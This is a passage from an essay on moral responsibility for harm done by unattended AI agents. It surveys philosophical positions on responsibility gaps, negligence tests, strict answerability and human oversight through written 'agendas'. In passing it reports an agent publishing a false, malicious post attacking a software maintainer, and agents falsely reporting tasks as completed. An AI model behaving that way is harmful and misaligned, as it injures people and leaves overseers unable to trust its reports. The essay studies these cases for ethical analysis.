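Three claims can't all be true: that the drone's commander doesn't control the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for it. Defenders of tracing typically reject the second, at least as a claim about control at the time of the harm. Himmelreich rejects the third, and so accepts an important limit on his argument. On his view, MJ Rathbun's user would be responsible for having risked a post like the one about Shambaugh, but strictly speaking not for that post itself.

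### The dilemma

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks believe there are no responsibility gaps. Their main argument, applied to users, is a dilemma. If starting the agent exposed others to a risk that the user should have recognised and avoided, the user was at fault, and we can trace the harm back to that fault. If it didn't, the harm is an accident like the sober driver's crash, and no blame is missing.

They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define one as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

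Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could say instead that blame would be fitting if a person had done the same thing, and that the victim loses something because there is nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this kind of reasoning the *anthropomorphic mistake*. They argue that artificial agents that can't respond to moral reasons are more like young children than adults, and that we don't think blame is missing when a young child does damage.

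But older children are a problem for the second half of the dilemma. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) discusses the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. Assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, Simpson and Müller conclude that nobody was fully morally responsible for his death. Yet nobody would call the murder an ordinary accident, even on that assumption. So the dilemma works for AI agents only if what they do is more like the sun in the driver's eyes than like what those boys did.

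Simpson and Müller don't think this helps Sparrow, who compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. The parents in the Bulger case hadn't given their sons a weapon and sent them out. Adults who do that with child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow. It is likewise negligent to give a learner driver the keys and let them drive alone. In both cases, someone hands a task to a person who isn't competent enough to do it. A user who starts an agent is more like the person who hands over the car keys than like the parents in the Bulger case.

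### Tolerable risks and control gaps

The dilemma requires us to distinguish risks we may impose on others from risks we may not. Simpson and Müller adapt the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a system has to be, given what it costs to build, how valuable it is, how much harm its failures are likely to do, and who bears that harm. Suppose a bridge built to the required standard collapses after heavy rain that we expect only once in 300 years. Nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. But a driver who takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons is responsible if it collapses.

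For some products, we can learn very little from a single failure. Simpson and Müller suppose that at most 1 in 1,000 patients who take a malaria drug should hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets this standard, because that depends on how many of the other patients hallucinate.

AI agents are more like drugs than bridges, in that one libellous post or a week without incident doesn't show whether starting the agent was too risky. Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set and enforce tolerable levels of risk, but a hobbyist who starts an agent at home largely decides that level, and strangers bear much of the risk.

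Simpson and Müller deny that killer robots create a responsibility gap, but they accept a "blameworthiness" gap. When a system fails in conditions it wasn't required to withstand, there may be nobody to blame, although someone may still be responsible, as a drug's manufacturer may be when the drug causes harm.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks draw the line using what they call a *control gap*. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. In practice, this means the agent poses an unacceptable risk to others. A control gap can exist before anything goes wrong, so the emphasis shifts from blaming someone to fixing the agent. Possible fixes include making the agent better at acting as moral reasons require, enabling people to intervene, adding technical barriers, and restricting where it operates.

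They assign the duty to close control gaps to "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, and don't list users. That omission matters less than it might seem, because users do similar work when they write an AI agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide where it can act. For example, a user who keeps an agent off public websites is acting much like a regulator who makes a rule to keep drones away from houses.

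In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a problem for such proposals to solve, and argues against both those who want to halt AI because of the gap and those who want to bridge it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke attribute to him the view that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Tigard therefore doesn't need to find a fault in the decision to start the agent. But with flexible practices we could blame users, companies or nobody, so flexibility alone doesn't settle whether a particular user is to blame.

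### Lending a right and delegating a task

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that the user's responsibility rests on a duty, not on foresight. In their view, a person's right to act without interference comes with a duty to respect the same right in others, and a person who violates the duty can forfeit the right, which is how they explain why the state may imprison people. A machine can't have the duty, so it has no right of its own to act freely. When someone uses a machine to pursue their goals, it acts on a right that the user has lent it, and the duty stays with the user. The user is therefore responsible whatever the odds of harm were. They exempt the manufacturer unless its own recklessness or negligence caused the harm.

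They say they are interested in responsibility in the sense of deserving blame or punishment, but one of their examples suggests something weaker. In it, you help an old man lift a piece of furniture into his car, and he turns out to be stealing it. They hold you responsible in a "restricted" sense. Perhaps you owe the owner an explanation and some help getting the furniture back, but it would be odd to punish you or even be angry with you. If careful users are responsible only in this sense, the argument shows that they are answerable but doesn't close the gap in blame.

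Porter separates these two questions. The person who deploys an autonomous system starts a task and authorises the system to do it in a human's place. According to Porter, this makes the consequences, even those nobody foresaw, as attributable to that person as if they had acted personally. The same applies to the developers and regulators who prepared and approved the system. "Attributable" means only that we may ask these people to justify their part in what happened.

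On Porter's account, a person responsible for a harm escapes blame only if they were not negligent, considered moral questions such as whether the risk falls fairly, and had a purpose that justified the risk. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta takes her self-driving car to the supermarket, and it hits a child. She is partly to blame if she was only enjoying a new toy, but may not be if she chose the car to reduce pollution. Porter concludes that unforeseen harms leave no gap in responsibility, but allows that sometimes no one is to blame for them.

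This is a strict standard. Many people drive ordinary cars for fun, and if a careful driver hits a child without being at fault, we don't usually blame them for lacking a better reason to drive. Porter defends the strictness by pointing out that autonomous systems can do surprising things when nobody can stop them, including things a human doing the same task might never have done. That is a good reason for caution, but the stricter standard would be hard to defend for a system much safer than a person.

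MJ Rathbun's user had a decent purpose, fixing bugs in scientific software, and would be more likely to fail Porter's test on negligence.

### An agent and a hired person

Suppose a shop owner hires a bookkeeper with good references to collect unpaid invoices, and the bookkeeper starts threatening customers. Hiring the bookkeeper led to the threats, but we mainly blame the bookkeeper, whose free choice came between the hiring and the harm. The owner shares the blame only if they were also at fault, for instance by ignoring earlier complaints or asking the bookkeeper to get the money by any means.

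Whether an AI agent's choice can interrupt the chain in this way depends on why the bookkeeper's does. The more plausible explanation is that the bookkeeper understood that threats are wrong, could have refused to make them, and can take the blame. On that explanation, if today's agents can't be morally responsible, as most writers in this debate assume, their choices don't interrupt the chain. Another explanation is that the owner couldn't predict or control the bookkeeper's choice, in which case an agent's choice could interrupt the chain too. But unpredictability isn't enough in other cases. Someone who lets a dog of unknown temperament loose in a playground is still responsible if it bites a child, even though they couldn't predict which child it would bite.

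Sparrow's argument requires the machine's choice to be strong enough to excuse the commander without making the machine responsible. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a similar idea from the legal scholar Neha Jain. A "strongly autonomous" robot acts for its own reasons and in light of its own experience, so a gap can open between an officer and the robot much as it does between two people. But with two people, the second can normally be blamed, and it isn't obvious that the officer should have the same excuse when nobody else can be.

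A person who delegates a task can still be responsible for the resulting harm when a human delegate freely chose to carry it out. Porter discusses a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's orders and makes the tenant homeless. If the eviction is wrong, the lawyer and the landlord are both responsible. Porter also thinks that delegates share responsibility when they deliberately exceed their instructions. An AI system could share responsibility in this way only if it could act deliberately in the relevant sense, and Porter doubts that current systems can.

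Employers also have more reason to trust a stranger than users have to trust an agent. A bookkeeper has references, signs a contract, and can lose the job or go to prison for misconduct. A user has to make up for the lack of these safeguards with narrow permissions, testing and checks, so it is easier to be negligent in starting an agent than in hiring a person.

A user can be responsible for starting an agent without inheriting the blame that a human employee would have deserved for the same actions. If an agent threatens customers, its user may be guilty of carelessness but hasn't threatened anyone. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also don't think the user has to take on the machine's share of the blame.

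### Testing a user for negligence

A common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand stated it in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while the man in charge of it was away. On Hand's test, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm times the size L of the loss:

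B < P × L

If the precaution only reduces the probability, P stands for the size of the reduction.

A freelance accountant might let an agent answer client email overnight. If the agent can read the whole mailbox and attach files, the main danger is that it sends one client's tax records to someone else.

- Without precautions, the chance of such a leak is 1 in 2,000 per night.
- A leak costs the client $40,000.
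- The expected loss is therefore $40,000 ÷ 2,000 = $20 per night.

The accountant could set the software to hold every message with an attachment until morning, then spend ten minutes checking them, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. If this prevents 90% of leaks, it saves $18 of expected loss per night, so the accountant is negligent not to do it. The accountant could also stay up and read every message before it goes out, which takes two hours and costs $120. Once the morning check is in place, staying up can save at most the remaining $2 of expected loss.

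| Precaution (invented figures) | Burden per night | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check attachments in the morning | $10 | $18 | Yes |
| Also read every message overnight | $120 | At most $2 | No |

The verdict depends heavily on the chance of a leak, which the accountant probably doesn't know. If it were 1 in 10,000, the morning check would prevent only $3.60 of expected loss, and skipping it wouldn't be negligent. The break-even point is 1 in 3,600. Whether the accountant is to blame for misjudging the chance depends on what a reasonable person could have found out about how often such agents fail.

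The test also leaves out the fact that the accountant saves the ten minutes while the client bears the loss. Simpson and Müller consider how costs are distributed when they set a tolerance level, and Porter requires that the risk be fair to those exposed to it. Either standard might require the morning check even when the test does not.

Now suppose the accountant does check the attachments every morning, which leaves a 1 in 20,000 chance of a leak per night. If 10,000 accountants do the same on 250 nights a year, we should expect 10,000 × 250 ÷ 20,000 = 125 leaks a year. None of these accountants is negligent on Hand's test. If the dilemma is right, all 125 leaks are accidents, and no responsibility is missing.

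### Small faults and large harms

The reply is weaker when the accountant is only slightly at fault. Suppose the accountant skips the morning check once, to save ten minutes, and that night the agent sends out the records that ruin a client. The accountant was negligent, so there is somebody to blame, but the fault was small and the harm was enormous. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a note that one could define a responsibility gap as a matter of degree, so that a gap exists when the available blame doesn't match the severity of the harm. Their dilemma doesn't remove this kind of gap because it concerns only whether anyone is at fault.

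Suppose a second accountant skips the same check on the same night, and nothing happens. If people are responsible only for the risks they take, as Himmelreich thinks, then the two are equally responsible, and neither has done anything terrible. One could say instead that the unlucky accountant is more to blame because a client was ruined, which would be a case of what philosophers call *moral luck*. Porter favours a compromise from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, on which the unlucky accountant is to blame for more things, including the client's ruin, but isn't more blameworthy.

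Defenders of the reply can point out that the same mismatch between blame and harm occurs in driving. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds may kill someone, while thousands of others do the same and arrive safely. We have no satisfying way to match blame to harm in these cases either, so if the mismatch is a responsibility gap, it existed long before AI agents.

Agents may still add something new, because they can do harm that looks deliberate. When a distracted driver hits someone, the driver's carelessness explains the crash, and there is no other wrong to account for. The post about Shambaugh reads as malicious, but if the user's account is true, the user was at worst careless, which is a lesser fault than malice and a different kind. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that looking for malice here repeats the anthropomorphic mistake. That seems right about blame, but Shambaugh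 would still be the subject of a post full of falsehoods, and the user could truthfully say they never meant it.

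## The reply that people must answer for harm even without fault

One reply to the gap argument is that Shambaugh has a right to ask the user about the post, and the user has a duty to answer, even if the user did nothing wrong. Shambaugh could believe that the user never intended the post and still want to know what they had told the agent, what they had done to prevent such a post, and whether they think it was wrong.

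Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), calls this kind of responsibility *strict moral answerability*. An eyewitness can report how a harm came about, but an answerable person has to explain what they were trying to do and what seemed good about it. Kiener proposes that two things together are enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

1. They caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
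2. They already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither requires fault, which is why he calls it "strict". Requiring a duty rules out many people who contributed. Shambaugh helped cause the attack by closing the request, but he had no duty to guard against attacks on himself, so this condition doesn't make him answerable.

On this view, people must answer for a harm even if they contributed only a little to it. In one of Kiener's examples, Dan owns a self-driving car and fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions and speeds up. One foggy day it does this, the tyres lose their grip, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and nobody was careless. Kiener thinks both Dan and the engineer who designed the software have to answer for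 the crash.

### The lorry driver

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe *agent-regret*, the sorrow of someone who wishes their own actions had played no part in a terrible event. A bystander can be sad about the death but can't feel agent-regret.

We wouldn't blame the driver, but most people would find it callous if he told the child's parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. An earlier article by Kiener, *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), treats the case as a paradox in which three claims are each plausible but can't all be true. It proposes strict answerability as the solution.

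The driver caused the death and, like all drivers, had a duty to guard against collisions, so he owes the parents an answer. He might say briefly that he did his best but failed for reasons outside his control. Kiener thinks he owes them this even if they already know that he took due care, because they have a claim to hear it from him.

The case is also a standard example of moral luck. Another driver who passed the same spot a minute earlier, driving just as carefully, has nothing to answer for. So on Kiener's view, luck can determine who has to answer without determining who is to blame. This is easier to accept than the idea that bad luck makes people more blameworthy, since having to talk to the parents isn't a judgment of the driver's character. The same distinction helps explain the case of the two accountants who skipped the same check on the same night. They were equally careless,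 but only one of them has to answer to a ruined client.

### Why the duty survives the accident

Kiener builds on a point from John Gardner, a philosopher of law. Gardner held that when we fail to do what we have reason to do, the reason "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who had a reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, have a reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. Gardner held that this is so even if the parents were justified in staying at home.

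Gardner's point doesn't apply directly to the lorry driver, because he did everything his duty required, but Kiener extends it to him. The driver's precautions were meant to keep people from getting hurt, and by bad luck they failed. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part in the death, explain what he did to prevent accidents, and assure the parents that he respects their rights and their child's. If he refuses, he shows them disrespect on top of their loss, which Kiener calls an *expressive harm*.

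Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains what we expect from the driver, though he doesn't think the case proves his view. Another possible explanation is that the driver simply has a duty not to be callous towards grieving people, and that this duty is stronger for him than for others because the parents most need to hear from him. He could then wrong the parents by how he treats them after the accident without being responsible for the accident itself. Kiener can reply that this explanation leaves out the parents' right to demand an answer. But as part of his argument, he needs to show that they have such a right and not only a strong interest in hearing from him.

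### Owing an answer and owing money

In law, *strict liability* means that a person can be convicted, punished or made to pay compensation just because of what they did, whatever their state of mind and even if they took care. Under strict answerability, a person who can show due care escapes blame. In the earlier example, careful accountants were behind 125 leaks a year. All of them might have to pay under a strict liability rule, whereas strict answerability requires each of them to give the client an explanation, and they may owe nothing more if it is a good one.

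*Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) also draws on reverse burdens of proof in criminal law, where the accused has to prove a point that the prosecution would otherwise have to disprove. A similar arrangement seems reasonable for harm done by agents, because the user usually has the evidence. If Shambaugh had needed to prove that MJ Rathbun's user was careless before the user owed him anything, he would have had to do it without the transcripts.

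### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. In his theory, people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgment. A harm reflects their judgment if they still endorse their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to look back and change how they make decisions. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians, and since he drove well, he has nothing to change.

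Shoemaker also has a more direct objection, which Baum and colleagues discuss. A person is answerable for something only if they had both the ability and the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The driver had no such opportunity if he couldn't have foreseen that a child would run into the road. A user who is asleep when an agent publishes a post seems to be in the same position.

Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against a harm, but he thinks this opportunity can come before the danger appears. A driver who brakes on seeing a child is responding to the reason not to hit the child, and so is a driver who has the brakes serviced that morning, because the point of servicing brakes is to avoid hitting people. So everyone with a duty to guard against a kind of harm has had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, even if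 the particular harm was unforeseeable.

This reply suits unattended agents well, because nearly all of the user's opportunities to take precautions come early. But it covers only kinds of harm that the user could take precautions against, and which harms count depends on how broadly we describe each kind. The user in Krook's story could have taken precautions against an agent misusing payment details, but hardly against one founding a religion. Whether this user must answer for the whole fraud therefore depends on how broadly we describe the harm, which was also a problem for foreseeability.

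Shoemaker could also grant that the driver had an early opportunity but point out that he used it perfectly, so he has nothing to answer for. The two philosophers might then agree about what the driver should say to the parents and disagree mainly about whether to call it responsibility.

### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply this view to the email assistant described earlier, which they call the secretary agent. Its user leads a research group. The agent drafts routine replies, schedules or declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention.

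Some of the harm such an agent can do comes from a pattern of messages rather than any single one. Each time it declines a meeting, there is a decent reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it declines far more students than journalists or collaborators. Or the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a fellow researcher who asked for it. Doing this once is sensible, but after half a dozen such emails the confidential work is circulating widely. Even if the group leader had approved every message, she might not have noticed the pattern.

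Baum and colleagues argue that she should therefore do much of her overseeing in advance, by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, which for this agent might look like this:

- **Purposes:** keep the correspondence moving, and put students before journalists when their requests compete.
- **Limits:** never send unpublished work outside the group without asking.
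- **Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle:** the group leader is committed to mentoring her students.
- **Triggers for handing back control:** ask her before declining the same student twice.

Nobody could write a complete agenda, and Baum and colleagues don't expect one. After the agent has worked for a while, the group leader reads what it did and revises the agenda. Some of what she cares about only becomes clear at this stage. For instance, she may not think to write down that students come first until she sees a week in which they didn't. She should also look at longer periods, because some patterns don't show up in a single week.

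By this standard, MJ Rathbun's user had written part of an agenda. It included a purpose and at least one limit, but the user also told the agent not to ask, which removed an important trigger for handing back control.

Baum and colleagues say that the group leader's duties come largely from her roles. As a supervisor she has to look after her students, and as a member of her institution she has to keep certain work confidential. They claim that she fulfils her duty to guard against harm by writing, checking and revising the agenda in earnest. They also adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against. When the agent forwards a manuscript to the wrong person, we should therefore ask whether her agenda and checks were adequate to her role, not whether she foresaw or controlled that email.

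### Tracking and tracing

The proposal builds on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of *meaningful human control* over automated systems, which sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the system's behavior responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would differ if those reasons differed. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

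Tracing in the theory of meaningful human control is a requirement on how people set up a system, and they can check it before anything goes wrong. The tracing in the previous section starts from a harm and looks for an earlier free choice that led to it. A user who starts an agent without understanding what it can do may fail the requirement, even though we may be able to trace a later harm back to that choice.

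Tracking is hard to achieve. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the reasons for braking or giving way and still ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary agent likewise responds to the full calendar, a reason to decline this meeting, but not to the group leader's commitment to her students, a reason to worry about the whole week. The agenda is supposed to make such long-term commitments explicit so that the agent can respond to them.

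Veluwenkamp, in separate work, raised a difficulty for using tracking to decide who is responsible, because some reasons apply to everybody. If an agent responds to the reason not to leak confidential work, we can't tell from that whose agent it is or who should answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to the person whose roles put them there, and accept that this limits their account to cases where such a person exists.

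### Three ways the secretary agent can do harm

An agent can cause harm even when its agenda is reasonable. Suppose the group leader forbids the agent to send out unpublished work and reads its logs every Friday. A journalist asks about her schedule, and the agent's reply mentions the title of an unannounced talk, which gives away a collaborator's result. Nothing in the earlier logs suggested that this might happen, and nobody has grounds to blame her. Baum and colleagues think she still has to answer to the collaborator. She can do this by showing the agenda, the agent's messages and her inspection records, and she would presumably add a rule about titles.

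She can also be negligent. Suppose she never told the agent that supervision meetings matter more than other meetings, then stopped reading the logs. Two months later, a student finds that the agent has declined every request to see her. Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that nothing was wrong, from an excuse, which admits the wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. After the first week, she might have had an excuse, because the pattern was hard to anticipate. After ignoring the logs for two months, she has neither a justification nor an excuse, and the student can blame her.

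In other cases, the software is at fault. The group leader might write a clear rule that the agent must ask before declining a student, and check the logs, but the agent declines students anyway. Or the software can't represent an exception, such as declining journalists unless they are old collaborators, so the agent declines all journalists. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable in these cases. They don't think that one person's responsibility reduces another's, so the group leader may have to answer as well.

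It will often be hard to tell negligence from a software fault. If an agent told not to share confidential work sends out a draft that nobody had marked as confidential, perhaps the group leader should have been clearer, or perhaps the agent should have understood. Each side will prefer the explanation that blames the other. Logs may not settle the question. As Baum and colleagues note, Shapira and colleagues observed agents reporting that they had completed a task when they hadn't, so a user who reads only the agent's summaries may see nothing wrong.

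Luck also affects whether the agenda covers the situation that comes up. Baum and colleagues consider the worry that people will mistake bad luck for negligence and conclude from the leak that her agenda must have been inadequate. They reply that she has to answer either way, and that bad luck can be told apart from negligence by distinguishing a justification, an excuse and a fault. That works if whoever judges her answer can set aside what they now know. A rule about talk titles looks obvious once a title has revealed a result, and the collaborator whose result got out may find it hard to believe that she couldn't have thought of it.

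### Taking responsibility for what isn't one's fault

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a prior duty. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they didn't understand something about being parents.

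Goetze calls the parents' relation to what their child did *moral entanglement*. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and someone or something else's begins. The parents shaped the child, but the child acted independently. Entanglement gives people who aren't to blame a reason to take on some of the duties of a guilty person, such as apologising, explaining and making amends. Goetze writes mostly about computing professionals, but thinks people who use and deploy autonomous systems are entangled with those systems too.

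MJ Rathbun's user is almost a literal example, because it is unclear whether the user or the agent wrote each line of SOUL.md.

Goetze allows that entanglement comes in degrees. People have an obligation to take responsibility when the connection is central to who they are, as parenthood usually is, but may have only some reason to when it matters less to them. Oddly, this implies that someone who runs an agent as a casual experiment and doesn't much care what becomes of it would owe its victims less than a devoted hobbyist would. Kiener's account avoids this result because it holds that a driver has a duty to guard against collisions however little driving means to them.

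Before he defended strict answerability, Kiener proposed that people can take responsibility at will. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI does create responsibility gaps, and claimed that someone involved in building or using a system could become answerable for its harm by declaring that they were. He compared this to promising, which also creates an obligation where there was none. People can't make themselves blameworthy this way, because blame requires a fault, and declaring that they accept blame doesn't create one. The philosopher David Enoch had made a similar proposal about the lorry driver, who in Enoch's view isn't responsible right after the accident but can and should take responsibility.

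An obvious weakness is that a user may keep quiet. Kiener considers the strongest objection to be that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He can reply that, under strict answerability, the people involved were answerable all along. Anyone who steps forward makes it fair for the victims to turn to them in particular, when singling them out might otherwise have been arbitrary. MJ Rathbun's user did step forward, but an anonymous statement only partly achieves this, because its author can disappear as soon as the questions become unwelcome.

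### Whether an answer is what was missing

A lack of explanations wasn't gap theorists' main worry. Sparrow wanted there to be someone we could justly punish for bombing soldiers who had surrendered. If the commander truthfully explains that every precaution was in place, there is still nobody to punish. Of the four gaps Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, strict answerability mainly addresses the moral accountability gap, and it leaves the culpability gap open when nobody is at fault.

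Even on accountability, the reply shows only that people have a duty to explain, not that they can. MJ Rathbun's user may owe Shambaugh an explanation of the attack without knowing why the model wrote it. Kiener allows that an answer can be short, or consist only of an acknowledgment or an apology, and Baum and colleagues say that the student keeps the right to an answer even if the group leader can't reconstruct how the agent weighed things. On these views, victims still have a right to an answer, but some will be entitled to very little.

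Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a gap only if we need someone to blame. He argues that once we have a fair and workable practice of answering for harm done by AI, it is unclear why we would still need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. Gap theorists then have to say what is still missing.

Kiener's reply is persuasive for the accountants' leaks. A client who gets an honest explanation doesn't also need a culprit, though the client may well want compensation. The reply is less persuasive when the harm resembles a deliberate wrong. If a human had written the post about Shambaugh, Shambaugh could have condemned the author for malice, and an account of the user's precautions doesn't replace that. Kiener could say that there was no malice to condemn, but his reply would then depend on the earlier claim that looking for it is a mistake.

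### What the view asks of ordinary users

Answering for a harm usually takes little effort, but supervising an agent in the way Baum and colleagues describe takes much more, because the user has to keep reading logs, notice patterns in them, and revise the agenda without contradicting it. They concede that this supervision will fail in practice if users have to do it all without support, even if the software is sound. They propose better tools, along with institutions that treat the time supervision takes as a necessary part of using an agent.

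A university might do that for the leader of a research group, but a hobbyist has no institution. Hobbyists also have fewer roles to draw on. Much of the group leader's agenda comes with her position, whereas MJ Rathbun's user had no position in relation to the maintainers of Matplotlib. Kiener can respond to this with his more general claim that everyone who develops or uses AI has a duty to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. But while drivers know roughly which risks are normal for driving, people are still finding out which are normal for agents, so it is less clear what a user has to answer for.

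Baum and colleagues also require the software to represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not just as a list of rules, to keep records that people can read, and to apply revisions promptly. They think current agents probably don't meet these requirements, and conclude that people should put off using agents for high-risk purposes until they do. So someone who uses an agent for such a purpose today is probably already at fault. Cases in which a blameless user has to answer for a harm would then mostly involve agents used for lower-risk purposes, such as managing email.

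### When written limits become a formality

A user could write a long agenda, tick a box every Friday and never change anything. Baum and colleagues take this danger seriously, citing research on how human involvement can lend legitimacy to decisions that the human didn't really control. They also expect some organisations to treat agendas as a way to satisfy regulators.

They reply that a real agenda includes reasons, while one written for show tends to be a flat list, and that a real inspection covers patterns across many actions. A user who does these things only for show hasn't fulfilled their duty. Since answerability doesn't depend on fault, nobody can escape it by producing the right documents. They claim only that this makes empty paperwork possible to recognise, not that it prevents it.

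The last of these replies works for answerability but not for blame. Users must answer for the harm, but whether anyone blames them depends on how good their answer is, and a large file of agendas and inspection records helps them give a good one. A careless user with tidy records may therefore escape blame more easily than a careful one who wrote little down. To tell them apart, the victim would have to compare the records with what the agent did and with what the user changed afterwards. Baum and colleagues accept that victims need recognised standing and resources to do this. Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity and the user's own statement.

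## Whether responsibility passes to developers, organisations or the agent itself

If MJ Rathbun's user deserves little or no blame for the attack on Shambaugh, perhaps the blame belongs to the model's developer, the programmers of OpenClaw, an organisation they work for, or even the agent.

### Many hands

When many people each contributed a little to a harm, the difficulty of assigning responsibility may simply be the problem of many hands. AIhub, a website about AI research, attributes this idea to the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

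Suppose an insurance company's email agent sends a customer's medical file to a stranger with the same surname. The model's developer knew the model occasionally mistook one person for another and considered the rate acceptable. The designer of the agent software let the agent send attachments by default. A manager at the insurer assumed someone had tested the agent, and the clerk who started it had never heard of the problem. Each contribution looks minor, and each person can point to somebody else who could have prevented the leak.

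Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap in AI is always an older problem. If AI systems can't be morally responsible, only people can, and the difficulty is the problem of many hands. If AI systems can be responsible, we should understand them through the idea of a collective that is responsible as a whole. In a 2024 abstract, Llorca Albareda lists what is still specific to AI: someone has to be responsible for the datasets and training criteria, and AI systems are more numerous and found in more places than earlier technologies were. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepts that there is a gap but denies that current AI raises a new kind of concern about responsibility.

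This fits the insurance company, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose a programmer working alone at home trains a model, writes the agent software and runs the agent. If the agent attacks a stranger in a way the programmer couldn't have foreseen, Matthias's argument applies just as well, even though only one person was involved. The problem of many hands explains why it's hard to find the person at fault among many people, but not how nobody could be at fault when there is only one candidate.

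Kiener thinks the real problem with many hands is that too many people are responsible. Everyone behind the insurance leak may have to answer to the customer, but holding them all answerable is impractical, because the customer would have to question four people at three companies just to find out what happened. Singling out a few of them is arbitrary and unjust.

### When an organisation is responsible

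*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible and penalise it through its assets or its permission to operate.

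List argues that "the company" is not just a name for the people in it, because an organisation can hold views and make decisions that don't match those of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an email agent. They agree to release it only if it is safe enough and customers need it, and they vote on these two conditions separately.

| | Safe enough? | Do customers need it? | Should we release it? |
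|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the agent even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List cites general results of this kind, which he and the philosopher Philip Pettit have used to argue that a company's responsibility can't always be reduced to its members' responsibility.

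In List's view, the members are responsible only if they knowingly carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the procedures behind it. All three directors helped to design the voting procedure, so even the two who opposed the release may bear some responsibility.

The idea of group responsibility helps when a company deploys an agent, but not much when a hobbyist does. List restricts it to organised groups, which excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. MJ Rathbun's user, the model's developer and OpenClaw's programmers had no common procedure for making decisions, so they were more like those pedestrians than an organised group.

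The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed a looser kind of group in 2018. He argued that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with people, who initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do, rather than on their own. Because people are in charge of the collaboration, he saw much less reason to worry about responsibility gaps. But a user who is asleep isn't supervising the agent, so for unattended agents Nyholm's view has to rely on the user having started the collaboration and being able to end it. This again makes the decision to start the agent central.

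### What developers know and shape

Developers often know much more than users about how an agent fails. Each of the careful accountants in the earlier example can expect one leak in 80 years, so most will never see one. But if all 10,000 use the same model, its developer can expect 125 leaks a year, which cost clients 125 × $40,000 = $5 million. If the developer could halve the leaks for less than $2.5 million a year and doesn't, it is negligent under Learned Hand's test. So the developer can be at fault for a leak even when no user is, provided that it receives enough complaints to notice the pattern.

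Developers also shape how an agent behaves. A user may write "Don't stand down", but how the model acts on that instruction depends on its training. Kiener lists the duties of different people developing a self-driving car. Engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual situations, and executives must keep commercial goals from overriding safety.

Developers usually lack knowledge of the particular situation. The insurer's clerk could have known that two customers had the same surname, while the model's developer knew how often the model confuses people. Either might have prevented the leak if they had known both facts. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies build the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes agents whose base model comes from one company, further training from another and data from a third. Each company can say that its own part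 worked and that the failure came from the combination.

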